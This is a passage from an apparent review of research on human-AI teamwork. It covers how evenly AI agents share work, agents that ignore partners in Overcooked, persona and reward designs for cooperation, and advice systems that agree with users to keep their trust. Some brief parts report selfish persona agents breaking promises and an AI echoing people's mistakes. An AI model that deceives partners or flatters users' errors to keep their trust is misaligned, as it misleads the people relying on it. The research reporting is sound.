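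Omit is therefore closer to a cooperative agent than to a balanced one, by the definitions used here. On the Friday report, an agent like Omit would leave alone the sections the person had started and write all the others, even if she had started very few.

Omit and a balanced agent address different causes of an uneven split. Omit helps when the person wants to contribute but the AI does the work first. A balanced agent refuses to do more than its share, which is meant for a person who would rather leave the work to the AI. A designer can't tell the cause from an eight-to-two split alone, and the wrong remedy could do harm. For example, an agent that stops after five sections doesn't help a person whose favourite sections were among those five.

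The results also show that assisting a partner and maximising the joint outcome, the two aims of Wang and colleagues' cooperative agent, can require different behaviour. When there were few targets, teams with Ignorant, the agent that did least for its partner, had the highest average score. An agent built only to maximise the joint outcome might sometimes have to take work away from the person.

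Some ways of leaving work to people do seem to lower the team's score. Mayer and colleagues name Ignorant and Omit as the reasonable choices when that score matters most, which implies that Divide, Delay and Bottom-Feeder lowered it. Delay deliberately worked more slowly, and people scored highest with it when targets were scarce, but they chose it in only half of its pairings. Holding an AI back can therefore increase a person's share of the work without making her like the AI more.

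### AI teammates that take over or step back

A three-minute round is too short to show whether people do more or less as they get used to an AI. Flathmann, Schelble and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the Impact of Varying Levels of AI Teammate Influence*, varied how much influence an AI teammate had over the team's shared resources. This influence grew over time in some conditions and shrank in others.

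People's own performance could stop improving when the AI's influence grew, while a decrease in its influence could encourage them to do better. People also felt more mental workload when the AI was highly influential. An AI that takes over part of a job doesn't necessarily make the rest feel easier, perhaps because the person has to keep adjusting to what it does.

This supports the worry that an AI that does more can leave people doing less, but there are at least two possible reasons for it. People may stop trying once the AI is handling the task, as employees do in Athey and colleagues' model. Or they may try as hard as before but have fewer resources left to work with, in which case a stalled score would be weak evidence about their motivation or skill. One way to tell the reasons apart would be to remove the AI at the end and measure how well people do without it.

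Some evidence suggests that people try less hard when they share a task with AI. In *Collaborating with Virtual Assistants in Organizations*, people who generally let others do the work in groups also tended to put in less effort with a virtual assistant. But this is a correlation between a general habit and behaviour with one assistant, so it doesn't show that a more helpful assistant would make people try less.

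If an AI does less and the person does more, the person's performance may improve, but the team's total performance can go up or down. Having the AI do less makes most sense when the person's skill matters in its own right, for instance because she is in training or may have to take over when the AI fails.

An AI that steps back on a schedule leaves more room for everyone, including people who have contributed a lot, whereas a balanced agent withdraws only from those who don't contribute.

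People weren't consistently more accepting of the AI when it improved their performance or reduced their workload. Flathmann and colleagues found that people accepted an AI teammate if it used its influence to serve their personal goals. A cooperative agent serves those goals, but doing so doesn't always meet the team's needs.

### When a good score hides poor teamwork

A team can reach a high score even if its members hardly work together. In *Who is Helping Whom?*, Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025) measured this in Overcooked, a cooking game that researchers often use to test AI partners. Two cooks share a kitchen, where they put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and deliver it. Both receive the same reward for each delivery.

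Their measure describes each action by what must be true before it can happen and what becomes true afterwards. Two actions by different players are interdependent if the first creates a condition that the second needs. For example, when one cook puts an onion on the counter, the other can then pick it up.

Such a pair counts as a "constructive interdependence" if it meets two further conditions:

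- The object ends up contributing to the goal, so the onion has to end up in a soup that the team delivers.
- The object doesn't go round in circles. The giver must not get it back in the same state, and the receiver must not have held it in that state before.

Without the second condition, two cooks could raise their teamwork score by passing one onion back and forth. In this game, constructive interdependence mostly means useful handovers.

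Biswas and colleagues paired students with agents trained by four leading methods for cooperating with unfamiliar partners. The main study had 31 participants and two kitchens. In one kitchen, neither cook could make a soup alone. In the other, either could, though passing onions across the counter was more efficient. The table gives average results for each training method. "Ignored" is the share of the person's attempts to coordinate that the agent didn't take up.

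| Agent | Optional teamwork: reward | Handovers | Ignored | Required teamwork: reward | Handovers | Ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76.2 | 1.9 | 70% | 56.9 | 11.4 | 38% |
| MEP | 50.0 | 0.9 | 82% | 44.1 | 8.7 | 40% |
| HSP | 41.1 | 1.4 | 81% | 60.6 | 12.1 | 41% |
| FCP | 22.6 | 1.0 | 98% | 35.3 | 7.1 | 37% |

Reward and constructive interdependence were strongly correlated (0.81) in kitchens that required teamwork, but the correlation was only 0.19 where teamwork was optional. Biswas and colleagues conclude that reward is a reliable sign of cooperation only when the kitchen requires teamwork.

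The strong correlation arises partly because teams in that kitchen can't deliver soup without handing items over, so teams that deliver more soup also make more handovers. With all four agents, teams made about one handover for every five points of reward, presumably because each soup needs the same number of items passed across. The weak correlation is more informative, because it means a designer can't infer from a good score that the two players helped each other.

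Two cooks who work side by side may be very productive with few handovers, but problems appear when an agent's partner depends on its response. Biswas and colleagues also paired the agents with a program that only placed onions on the counter for the other cook to use. Two of the four agents, HSP and FCP, then scored no points. With people, the same agents had scored 41 and 23 points in the same kitchen, which suggests that people had been making up for partners that didn't respond to them.

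The figures for ignored attempts need some caution because the measure treats putting an onion on the counter as an invitation, when a player may just want her hands free. Even so, the agents ignored many more of these moves when they could do the job alone, which fits the idea that they had learned in training to work independently.

In a preliminary test, Biswas and colleagues added a bonus for constructive interdependence to the agents' training. The agents learned to produce more of it, and their task reward stayed about the same. The test was in simulation, so it doesn't show whether people would find these agents better partners.

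Interdependence also differs from balance. If the person and the agent each write five sections of the Friday report without reading the other's, they contribute equally, but neither helps the other. Counting sections would not show this lack of help, just as the reward does not show it in the kitchen where teamwork is optional.

### Slowing an AI to human pace

If an AI leaves people too little to do because it is fast, the obvious remedy is to slow it down. *Temporal Alignment Impacts Human–AI Collaboration in a Cooperative Task* (Roessling, McDonald and Gonzalez, 2026) reports an experiment that tried this in the game Overcooked. With 91 people, the AI acted at its natural speed, choosing an action in every frame of the game. With another 85, it waited between actions for intervals drawn from recordings of human players. Each person played 20 rounds and earned 20 cents for every soup the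 team delivered.

People did more of the work than the fast AI at every stage, from putting onions in the pot to delivering the soup. Roessling and colleagues point out that the AI had trained only with partners as fast as itself, so a human partner was unlike any in its training. A fast AI evidently does more of a shared job only if it can also work around a slower partner.

With the slowed AI, the players settled into clearer roles, with the AI concentrating on onions and people doing more of the plating and delivery. They also divided the work more evenly, as measured by what Roessling and colleagues call within-team complementarity, which rose from 1.27 to 1.39. This was a fairly large increase compared with how much teams varied (d = 0.73).

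To compare output, Roessling and colleagues divided the number of soups that mixed teams delivered by the number from the better of two comparison teams, one with two people and one with two AIs. The result was 0.13 with the fast AI and 0.75 with the slowed one. Most of this increase could come from a lower standard of comparison, because two fast AIs delivered far more soup than two people, while two slowed AIs delivered about the same amount as two people. Roessling and colleagues say that slowing the AI didn't improve overall team performance.

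Mixed teams with the slowed AI still delivered less than teams of two people. The study therefore shows better balance without better output. The slowdown changed the AI's pace but not its goals, which included neither a larger share for itself nor a rule about fairness.

Some of the remaining shortfall may come from how people treat a partner they believe to be a machine. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), teams told they had an AI member did worse than all-human teams, although a human expert secretly controlled the "AI". The gap widened as the task got harder. This resembles the machine penalty, but it arose in shared work rather than a choice about money. The expert may also have played differently when posing as an AI, so the teammates' belief isn't the only possible cause.

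### A shared task with conflicting interests

In the games so far, both players had the same goal. *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation* (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2022) describes an older experiment that combined a shared space with a social dilemma. In its game, Coins, two players of different colours move around a small room and pick up coins of either colour. A player earns one point for any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses two points.

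Each player gains by taking every coin in reach, but the pair does best if both take only coins of their own colour. Taking a coin of one's own colour adds one point to the pair's total, and taking one of the other player's colour subtracts one. Two players who take both colours equally often therefore have a combined score of zero. The selfish agents in the study did roughly this when they trained with copies of themselves.

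McKee and colleagues trained two selfish agents on their own reward alone and two prosocial agents on their partner's reward as well. The prosocial agents collected fewer coins but learned to leave their partner's coins alone. One agent of each kind was clumsy because it made a random move half the time.

The 501 participants took part in one of three studies:

- In the first, 101 people played with all four agents, compared them in pairs and earned 10 cents a point.
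- In the second, 99 people also played with all four agents and compared them, but earned 2 cents a point under rules that added two points to every outcome, so that nobody could lose points.
- In the third, 301 people each met one agent under these altered rules and then chose between playing another paid round with it and playing alone.

People preferred the prosocial agents in the first two studies. In all three, they rated those agents warmer, and warmth predicted which agent they favoured. In the third study, each extra step on the warmth scale roughly doubled the odds that a person would choose to play with the agent again. These choices are better evidence of preference than those in Mayer and colleagues' game, because they had consequences for the people making them.

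People had this preference partly because they earned more with a partner that left their coins alone. But their ratings of the agent's warmth and competence predicted their choices better than their scores did. People gave these ratings after playing, so the ratings may partly reflect how the agent had treated them, including things that a total score doesn't capture.

Surprisingly, in the first two studies, the more competent people rated an agent compared with another, the less they tended to prefer it. They also preferred the clumsy selfish agent to the efficient one, probably because a clumsy selfish agent takes fewer of its partner's coins. In the third study, perceived competence made no clear difference to whether people played with the agent again.

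This work predates the widespread use of agents built on language models, and its agents couldn't talk. Mayer and colleagues later drew on the study's findings about warmth and competence when they designed their five agents. Their game had a single team goal, so an agent could no longer make money at its partner's expense, and people still preferred the agents that gave way.

### Agreement and conflict with the money games

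People's preferences in the shared tasks match those in the 2026 experiment. Wang and colleagues' participants rated the cooperative agent as more likeable, fair and trustworthy than the balanced one, and people in Coins and the target game also favoured agents that left more for them. But Wang and colleagues' participants, who were students, cooperated less with the cooperative agent, so a person's choice of partner doesn't reveal how they will treat that partner.

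Many of McKee and colleagues' participants felt guilty about exploiting the prosocial agents, which McKee and colleagues see as conflicting with Karpus and colleagues' finding that people were keen to exploit a benevolent AI. One participant wrote of having "tried not to take many points from them", but another admitted, "I stole some of their coins because it was easy." People can feel guilty about an agent and still take its coins. Karpus and colleagues also found that people felt less guilt towards a machine than towards a person, which McKee and colleagues couldn't test because their study had no human partners.

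The findings on intelligence conflict more sharply. In the labelled versions of the 2026 experiment, people cooperated more with agents that seemed more intelligent, while in Coins they preferred agents that seemed less competent. But the first result measures cooperation and the second measures preference. Someone may cooperate more with a partner that understands the game and still prefer to play with one that is easier to beat.

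The results on equality also seem to conflict, possibly because the points represented different things in the two games. In the American trust game, where points were worth money, about two thirds of people kept all 100 when their partner was a machine. In the target game, where each player's own points only recorded who had done the work, people preferred agents that kept the scores close. People may want to share an enjoyable activity evenly but still keep more of the money for themselves.

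This limits what we can infer about office work from the target game. Chasing targets for three minutes is meant to be fun, and the person gives up nothing by doing more of it. If office work is dull or takes up someone's evening, they may be happy for the AI to do most of it. People probably want a meaningful share most when they enjoy the work, care about it or expect others to judge them on it.

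These studies don't directly compare balanced agents with cooperative ones. None of the agents withdrew help because its partner had stopped contributing, and the agents in Coins were either selfish or prosocial. Experimenters could test the comparison well in Coins by adding one agent trained to give its partner's reward some weight, but less than its own, and another that takes its partner's coins only after losing some of its own. They could then count how many of each agent's coins people took, how much each side earned and which agent people chose to play with again.

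## Studies of office work and decisions made with AI

In office work, a person and an AI teammate usually work toward the same result. Experiments have varied the AI's manner, such as how warmly it talks or how readily it agrees, but not how much weight it gives to its own interest. The results are therefore only indirect evidence for choosing between a balanced agent and a cooperative one. They do show how people divide work with an AI that never withholds effort, and what can go wrong when it agrees too easily.

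### Making advertisements with a person or an AI

In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2026) asked people to make online ads for a think tank's annual report. They built a platform called Pairit, where two partners edit the same ad while chatting. Each ad had a headline, two other pieces of text and an image, which the partners could pick from seven stock pictures or create with an image generator.

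The platform randomly paired each participant with either another participant or an AI agent, and didn't reveal which until the end. The agent ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Every ten seconds, the software sent the model the current ad, the chat and a record of its earlier actions, and prompted it to either act or do nothing. The agent could do everything a human partner could except submit an ad.

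The analysis covers 2,234 of the 2,310 people who completed the task. Of these, 1,258 worked with the AI and 976 with another person. Each received $9 and could win a $100 prize for making many good ads. Everyone had the same 40 minutes, so no one could finish early by leaving the work to a partner. This removes one of the main reasons to free-ride in a real office.

#### Output and quality

People with an AI partner made 50% more ads per person than people who worked in pairs, but fewer ads per team. Based on the published counts, a person with an AI made about 5.8 ads and two people together made about 7.6. An employer with two workers would therefore get about 11.6 ads by giving each an AI, and 7.6 by pairing them with each other.

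The experiment had no group of people working alone, so these figures don't show how much the AI contributed. If one person alone could make five or six ads in 40 minutes, the AI didn't increase the number of ads, and the result would mean only that two people slow each other down.

Independent raters scored the ads on seven-point scales. Human-AI teams' ads scored 0.33 points higher for text and 0.13 points lower for images than ads from teams without AI. Raters said they were about equally likely to click on either group's ads. The human-AI teams' ads were also more similar to one another.

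Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the ads on the social network X, where they appeared 4.9 million times. Better text brought slightly more clicks, and better images made each click slightly cheaper. Apart from these effects of quality, the kind of team that made an ad had no detectable effect on its results. The differences in quality between teams were also too small to matter much. Based on the published estimates, the human-AI teams' better text would raise clicks by about 1.5%, and their weaker images would add about four cents to the cost of each click, which was more than $11.

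#### Who wrote the text

The AI wrote 58% of the text on average, and people with an AI partner made 62% fewer direct edits than people with a human partner. They also sent 62% more messages, and a larger share of their messages was about the task. Many people evidently directed the AI instead of writing the text themselves.

The comparison figure for human pairs is 50% by construction, so this result does not test claim (b), that a more cooperative agent makes contributions less even. If one person writes 90% of the text and the other 10%, their shares still average 50%, so the human pairs may have split the work very unevenly. Testing claim (b) would require comparing the gap between the two partners within each team.

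The measure also counts only characters of text, so it leaves out the work of choosing an image, planning the ad and telling the AI what to write. The software attributed any edit that added more than ten characters at once to the AI, which may have included text that a person pasted in. Even if the 58% share is accurate, it is far from the eight-to-two split in the Friday report.

People who recognised their partner as an AI left about four percentage points more of the writing to it than those who took it for a person. Ju and Aral suggest that people avoid giving a human colleague too much work because of fairness norms, but don't feel this restraint with an AI. That fits evidence from money games that people feel less obliged to machines. However, people who are used to AI may both recognise it sooner and delegate more, so recognition may not be the cause.

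In the human-AI teams, people who delegated more to the AI produced better text but submitted fewer ads, and their images were no better. Delegation seems to have helped where the AI was good at the task. These findings are also correlations, because people chose how much to delegate.

### Giving the AI a personality

How well a cooperative agent works might depend on how it comes across. Ju and Aral (2026), in *Personality Pairing Improves Human-AI Collaboration*, examine this with the same 1,258 human-AI sessions. Before the task, participants answered a ten-question survey on the "Big Five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to worry). The experimenters prompted each AI agent to be high or low on each trait, chosen at random.

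#### Teamwork and the balance of contributions

Afterwards, participants rated six aspects of teamwork, including whether the partners' contributions were balanced. Participants who were themselves agreeable and conscientious gave higher ratings on all six. Ju and Aral report that an agreeable AI had no average effect on teamwork or on the quality of the ads.

There is also no good evidence that matching particular people with particular AI personalities improved teamwork. Five human traits and five AI traits make 25 combinations, so some will look important by chance. No single combination had a significant effect after a correction for this. Together, the combinations affected the social side of teamwork, such as mutual support, but not the side that includes balance of contributions.

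The paper's discussion nonetheless states that pairs of conscientious people and conscientious AIs showed more effort and cohesion, which is more than these results support. Ratings of balance measure impressions, so a better test would also compare how much text the agreeable and disagreeable agents wrote.

#### Which pairings made better ads

The pairings had clearer effects on the ads:

| Participant's trait | AI trait linked to better ads | AI trait linked to worse ads |
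|---|---|---|
| Extraverted | Extraverted (text) | Conscientious |
| Conscientious | Conscientious, open | Agreeable |
| Open | Conscientious (text) | Agreeable (text) |
| Agreeable | – | Extraverted (text), open (images) |
| Neurotic | – | Conscientious |

The largest effects were negative: 0.33 standard deviations for extraverted people with a conscientious AI, 0.28 for conscientious people with an agreeable AI, and 0.16 for neurotic people with a conscientious AI. An agreeable AI also led extraverted people to submit more ads, so the same AI trait could increase one person's output and lower the quality of another's.

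The 0.28 compares the effect of an agreeable AI on the most conscientious people with its effect on the least conscientious. It could arise because the AI made careful people's ads worse, made careless people's ads better, or both, so it doesn't by itself show that careful people should avoid an agreeable AI. Most people also differ in conscientiousness by much less than these two extremes.

The field test does little to confirm the findings on rated quality. Ju and Aral ran 1,152 of the human-AI ads on X and highlighted neurotic people paired with a neurotic AI, whose ads had a 55% higher click-through rate. That pairing isn't among those with a notable effect on rated quality. The ads in the whole field test received only about four clicks each, so an estimate for one of 25 pairings could be far off.

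The title's claim that pairing "improves" collaboration is also stronger than the study supports, because the study assigned personalities at random. Nobody has yet shown that matching each person to a recommended personality produces better ads. Ju and Aral acknowledge this, and disclose that they co-founded a company that sells AI personalisation. Their results come from one 40-minute task with one model, and newer models have since overtaken it.

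### Agreeableness, deference and cooperation

Ju and Aral describe agreeable AI as essentially sycophantic, meaning that it tells people what they want to hear. This runs together traits that a designer needs to keep apart:

- **Agreeableness** is a manner. An agreeable agent is warm, polite and encouraging.
- **Deference** concerns disagreements. A deferential agent gives way when its partner's judgement or instruction differs from its own.
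- **Cooperation** concerns aims, here the joint result or the partner's good.

Suppose the person working on the Friday report has used last year's sales figures by mistake. A deferential agent builds its own sections on those figures, while a cooperative agent tells her they are wrong because she needs the report to be right. Whether it tells her warmly or bluntly affects how agreeable it is, but doesn't change its aim.

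An agent that contradicts her in this way is responding to her mistake, not protecting an interest of its own. A balanced agent might also refuse a request from her, but because she has done too little of the work.

Friendly words don't guarantee cooperation either, as the selfish agent's broken promises in the 2026 experiment showed.

In the advertising task, the AI's deference doesn't seem to come only from agreeableness. Ju and Aral had a language model label the chat logs from the three pairings with the largest effects. In each, the AI pushed back slightly less and took direction slightly more than an AI prompted to be low on the same trait. Two of those pairings involved a conscientious AI rather than an agreeable one. A model told to be diligent may follow instructions more closely. The differences were small, so they can explain at most part of the drop in quality.

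This affects how to interpret claim (a), that people cooperate less with a more cooperative agent. If Wang and colleagues' participants rated the cooperative agent low on intelligence because it seemed too compliant, an agent that disagreed when it had good reason might do better while still helping as much. Experimenters could test this by giving agents the same rule for when to help and varying only how readily they disagree.

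### When an AI should agree and when it should correct

People may stop listening to an AI that contradicts them. Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, study this problem for AI that gives advice while a person makes the final decision. Their "aligned" AI learns to agree with the person's judgement where she is confident, and their "complementary" AI learns to be right where she is unsure. Both serve the same goal, a correct decision, so neither is a balanced agent.

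#### A model of who follows advice

In their model, a person who is confident enough about a case ignores the AI and follows her own judgement. When she is less confident, she follows the AI's advice with a probability that depends on how often it agrees with her in the cases she feels sure about:

chance of following the advice = 1 − share of confident cases in which the AI disagrees with her

So if the AI contradicts 40% of her confident judgements, she takes its advice in 60% of the cases where she is unsure and relies on her own judgement in the rest.

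Take an insurance assessor who is right half the time when she is unsure. The table applies the model to three AIs with invented accuracy rates:

| AI | Disagrees when she is confident | Right when she is unsure | Chance she follows it | Her accuracy when unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 5% | 55% | 95% | 55% |
| Complementary | 40% | 90% | 60% | 74% |
| Switches between the two | 5% | 90% | 95% | 88% |

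She nearly always listens to the aligned AI, but its advice adds little to what she already knows. The complementary AI gives much better advice, but she ignores much of it. An AI that agreed with her in one kind of case and corrected her in the other would have both advantages.

#### Why a single model struggles

Amin and colleagues illustrate the conflict with simulated college admissions. For privileged applicants, test scores better predict whether the college should admit them, and the committee is confident. For underprivileged applicants, school grades are the better predictor, and the committee is unsure. A simple model that gives each feature one fixed weight can't suit both groups. If the groups are the same size, it weights scores and grades about equally, which is wrong for both groups.

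They also prove that, for models of this kind, when agreement and accuracy conflict, each further gain in agreement reduces accuracy in the unsure cases by a larger amount. The loss per unit of agreement gained grows without limit as the model approaches the best possible agreement. The tradeoff is worse if people are often wrong when they feel confident.

Part of the simulated conflict arises because the single model had less information. The switching system was given each applicant's group, while the single model received only scores and grades. A single model that also received the group, and could weight the features differently for each one, might avoid much of the tradeoff. The proof therefore doesn't rule out a capable model that identifies the kind of case it faces and responds accordingly.

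#### The switching method

Amin and colleagues propose training the two specialists separately and choosing between them for each case. Ideally, the choice would depend on how confident the person is, but software can't observe that directly. Their method, the Rational Routing Shortcut, instead compares the specialists' confidence and shows the person the advice of the more confident one.

They prove that the shortcut is almost as accurate as switching with perfect knowledge if two conditions hold. The aligned model must be more confident than the complementary model whenever the person is confident. If it is also more confident in some cases where she is unsure, it must be nearly as accurate as the complementary model in those cases. These conditions are demanding because they come close to assuming that the models' confidence reveals the person's.

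A further result gives a minimum for the gain from using two models, measured as a reduction in a combined error score:

gain ≥ ½ × (2α − 1) × μ × *p*(1 − *p*) × *D*²

Here α is how often the person is right when confident, and *p* is the share of cases in which she is confident. *D* is the distance between the two specialists' settings, and μ is how sharply errors rise as a model moves away from its best settings. The guaranteed gain is largest when confident and unsure cases are equally common, and it falls by almost two thirds if 90% of cases are of one kind. It falls by three quarters if the person is right in 60% of her confident cases instead of 90%.

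The admissions simulations followed the same pattern. Switching helped most when the two groups needed very different models, were about the same size and were easy to tell apart. It still helped when the system sometimes got an applicant's group wrong.

#### The test on real images

For a more realistic test, Amin and colleagues used photographs of five kinds of everyday object, which people recognise easily, and five dog breeds, which they often confuse. People on their own were right 65.1% of the time.

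| AI | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, trained for its own accuracy | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Aligned | 61.7% | 60.7% |
| Complementary | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| Single model trained for the team's accuracy | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Switching, with perfect knowledge of the person's confidence | 80.4% | 74.8% |
| Switching, with the shortcut | 82.6% | 75.1% |

The shortcut made the team about six percentage points more accurate than a standard AI did, and about four points more accurate than the best single model. People did worse with the aligned AI than alone, so agreement without good advice was harmful.

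Amin and colleagues used real photographs but simulated the teams. They based the simulated people's answers and confidence on a pilot study with 4,644 human labels, then used their own model of reliance to decide when each person took the AI's advice. The test therefore shows how large the gain would be if people behaved as the model assumes, but not whether real people trust an AI more because it agrees with them.

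The switching system was also more than seven points more accurate alone than with a person. For accuracy alone, the best choice in this test would be to leave the person out. Switching makes more sense when a person has to keep the final say, for example because she is responsible for the decision. The researchers stopped training each model at about human accuracy so that people would have something to contribute. A stronger single model might have narrowed the gap.

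#### Agreeing with mistakes

The aligned model learns the person's judgements, including her mistakes. Copying her mistakes does no harm in the reliance model, because there she ignores advice whenever she feels confident. A real assessor might take the AI's agreement as confirmation and become surer of a wrong decision, whereas disagreement might have made her check the file again. If she found out that the system sometimes agreed with her just to keep her trust, she would have good reason to trust it less.

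Honest advice may do little harm by comparison. Suppose the assessor is right in 90% of her confident cases, and the designer replaces the aligned model with one that is always right in those cases. It would contradict her in only 10% of them, so by the same formula she would follow its advice in 90% of her unsure cases. Her accuracy in the unsure cases would be 86%, compared with 88% when the system agrees with nearly everything she is sure of. That two-point loss could easily be worthwhile if even a few of the contradictions led her to correct a mistake. But if she were often wrong when confident, honest advice would contradict her more often and, by this formula, she would trust it less.

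## How an agent's weight on its own interest is set and measured

The office experiments did not vary how much weight the AI put on its own interest, but a designer can do so by changing the reward the agent learns from, writing a rule for when it cooperates, or describing a character in a prompt. These methods differ in how precisely they control the agent's behaviour, and changing the reward requires access to the agent's training.

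### Weighting the partner's reward

In reinforcement learning, a designer can mix the partner's points into the agent's own reward:

reward = cos(θ) × own points + sin(θ) × partner's points

The angle θ is the agent's social value orientation. At 0° only the agent's own points count, and at 45° both players' points count equally. At 22.5° a partner's point counts about 0.41 times as much as the agent's own, which fits the definition of a balanced agent. McKee and colleagues trained their Coins agents this way, at 0° (selfish) and 45° (prosocial).

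The table applies the formula to the prisoner's dilemma from the 2026 experiment. Each cell gives the agent's reward for cooperating, then for defecting.

| θ | If the human cooperates | If the human defects |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 70 or 80: defect | 10 or 40: defect |
| 22.5° | 91 or 78: cooperate | 40 or 52: defect |
| 45° | 99 or 64: cooperate | 64 or 57: cooperate |

At 22.5°, the agent's choice depends on how likely it thinks the human is to cooperate. Cooperating has the higher expected reward when that probability is above about 47%.

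In this game, the agent's behavior changes in steps as the angle increases. Every angle between about 9.5° and 37° produces the same conditional pattern, while an angle slightly below that range produces a selfish agent and one slightly above it produces an unconditional helper.

The same angle can also produce different behaviour in another game, so a designer can't carry it over and expect the same disposition. In Coins, an agent that takes a coin of its partner's colour gains one point and the partner loses two. At 22.5°, the weighted gain is 0.92 and the weighted loss is 0.77, so an agent that treated each coin as a separate choice would take it. The agent would leave such coins alone only above about 27°.

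The formula also needs a number for the partner's payoff. A game supplies one, but for the Friday report the designer would have to put values on the person's free evening and her interest in particular sections. Misjudging those values changes the agent's behaviour, as a wrong angle does.

### Penalising unequal scores

Hughes and colleagues, in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018), turned Fehr and Schmidt's formula into a reward for learning agents. In a group of *N* players, an agent's reward at each step is:

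own points − α/(*N* − 1) × (sum of its shortfalls behind others) − β/(*N* − 1) × (sum of its leads over others)

The shortfalls and leads come from running scores. Each player's running score is the previous running score multiplied by a factor below one, plus the points just earned, so old points gradually fade. The agent therefore responds to recent history as well as to the current step.

Suppose an agent with α = 1 and β = 0.3 plays one round of the prisoner's dilemma against a human with the same running score:

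- If she cooperates, cooperating gives it a reward of 70 and defecting gives it 80 − 21 = 59, so it cooperates.
- If she defects, cooperating gives it 10 − 70 = −60 and defecting gives it 40, so it defects.

When the scores start level, no positive values of α and β make this agent cooperate with someone who defects, whereas a high enough θ does. But if the agent is well ahead, it may cooperate to let her catch up. With β = 0.5 and a lead of 100 points, cooperating with a defector gives it a reward of −5, and defecting gives it −10 (ignoring the fading). This reward is a natural choice when the goal is an even split over time, because it penalises unevenness directly.

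An agent penalized for being behind can also reduce its penalty by lowering the other player's score instead of raising its own. In one of Hughes and colleagues' games, agents shared an orchard that they could exhaust. Those penalized for being behind punished others for overharvesting by temporarily removing them from play, which helped preserve the orchard. But people would be much less likely to welcome an office assistant that obstructed a colleague because she was ahead.

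With either reward, the designer chooses what the agent learns to pursue, but the agent's behaviour also depends on the partners it trains with, as with the fast AI in Overcooked.

### A fixed rule

A designer can also write the rule directly. For a repeated two-player game, the rule can be four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of the previous round. A forgiving version of tit-for-tat always cooperates after the partner cooperates, and cooperates with probability *g* after the partner defects.

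Forgiveness is useful when the partner retaliates too. If she also plays tit-for-tat and defects once by mistake, a strict agent defects in return, and the two keep alternating defections. Each averages 45 points a round instead of 70. An agent that forgives one defection in three retaliates only twice, on average, before cooperation returns.

Too much forgiveness makes defection profitable. A person who always defects earns 80 points in the first round and an average of 40 + 40*g* in each later round. With δ again as the chance of another round, she does at least as well by always cooperating when:

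δ × (1 − *g*) ≥ 0.25

With δ = 0.9, the agent can forgive up to 72% of defections if she knows the rule. If she has to work the rule out from a few rounds, an agent that forgives 70% of defections may look much like one that forgives them all, so a lower figure is probably safer.

A fixed rule is the most predictable of these methods, and anyone can check whether the agent follows it. However, it can be hard to decide what counts as a defection. This is easy in a game with two buttons, but a missing section of the Friday report could mean laziness, illness or a misunderstanding. One compromise is to have a language model hold the conversation and interpret what happened, then use the written rule to decide whether the agent should keep helping.

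### A persona prompt

A persona prompt takes minutes to write and needs no training, but it gives the designer much less control. For example, the "fair" persona puts its own benefits ahead of its partner's, but the prompt gives no number for how much more they count.

Wang and colleagues tested their personas on four language models from 2023 and 2024: OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The agents exchanged messages and played the same prisoner's dilemma as the human participants. Each model played only against itself, and each persona made 500 choices in every pairing.

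On all four models, balanced agents cooperated less than cooperative agents and more than selfish ones, as intended. They cooperated least with selfish partners. But the amount of cooperation produced by the same "fair" prompt varied by model. With selfish partners, balanced agents cooperated most on GPT-4 and least on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They also broke the fewest promises on GPT-4 and the most on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

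Some of this variation may come from the partners. A selfish agent on one model may write more convincing promises than a selfish agent on another, so a balanced agent could face a harder test with the same prompt. Testing every model against the same scripted partners would remove this difference. Even so, a designer who copies the prompts to a new model can expect the personas' ranking by cooperation to carry over more reliably than their exact cooperation rates.

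Cooperation rates also don't show how much weight the agent gives to its partner's points, because they depend on what it expects the partner to do. If the agent expected people to cooperate as often as they did with the labelled balanced agent in 2026 (an estimated 39% to 50% of rounds), it would have to give their points a weight of at least roughly 0.40 to 0.46, relative to its own, before cooperating made sense. If it believed their promises and expected 80% to cooperate, a weight of 0.25 would be enough.

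### What models do without a persona

A prompt adds to a model's existing tendencies, which differ greatly between models. Li and Shirado compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They ran models released between May 2024 and February 2025 through one-round games, 100 times each.

| Share of runs with cooperation | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
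|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 96% |
| OpenAI o1 (reasoning) | 16% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 96% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 3% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 99% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 96% | 93% |

The drop from the ordinary to the reasoning version varied greatly. It was only four to six points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is the cleanest comparison because extended thinking is a setting on a single model. The other pairs may also differ in their training. DeepSeek-V3 cooperated little even without explicit reasoning.

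Li and Shirado also prompted GPT-4o to reason in fifteen steps before playing the public goods game, and its cooperation fell from 96% to 33%. The model wrote the steps itself, and in one example the last step was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest". The content of the steps, as well as the extra reasoning, may have lowered cooperation. The balanced agent in the 2026 experiment also reasoned step by step but cooperated most of the time, so a persona can probably offset some of this effect.

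In a ten-round version with groups of four, groups made up entirely of o1 earned 81% less than groups made up entirely of GPT-4o. Petrova (2025), in *Smarter AI models show more selfish behavior*, quotes Li as saying that selfish behaviour was contagious and dragged down cooperative models by 81%, but that figure matches the gap between the unmixed groups, where neither model could influence the other. The mixed groups are better evidence of contagion. In groups with two of each model, cooperation settled below 50%, but the influence went both ways, because o1 cooperated more when it played with GPT-4o.

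#### Repeated play with newer models

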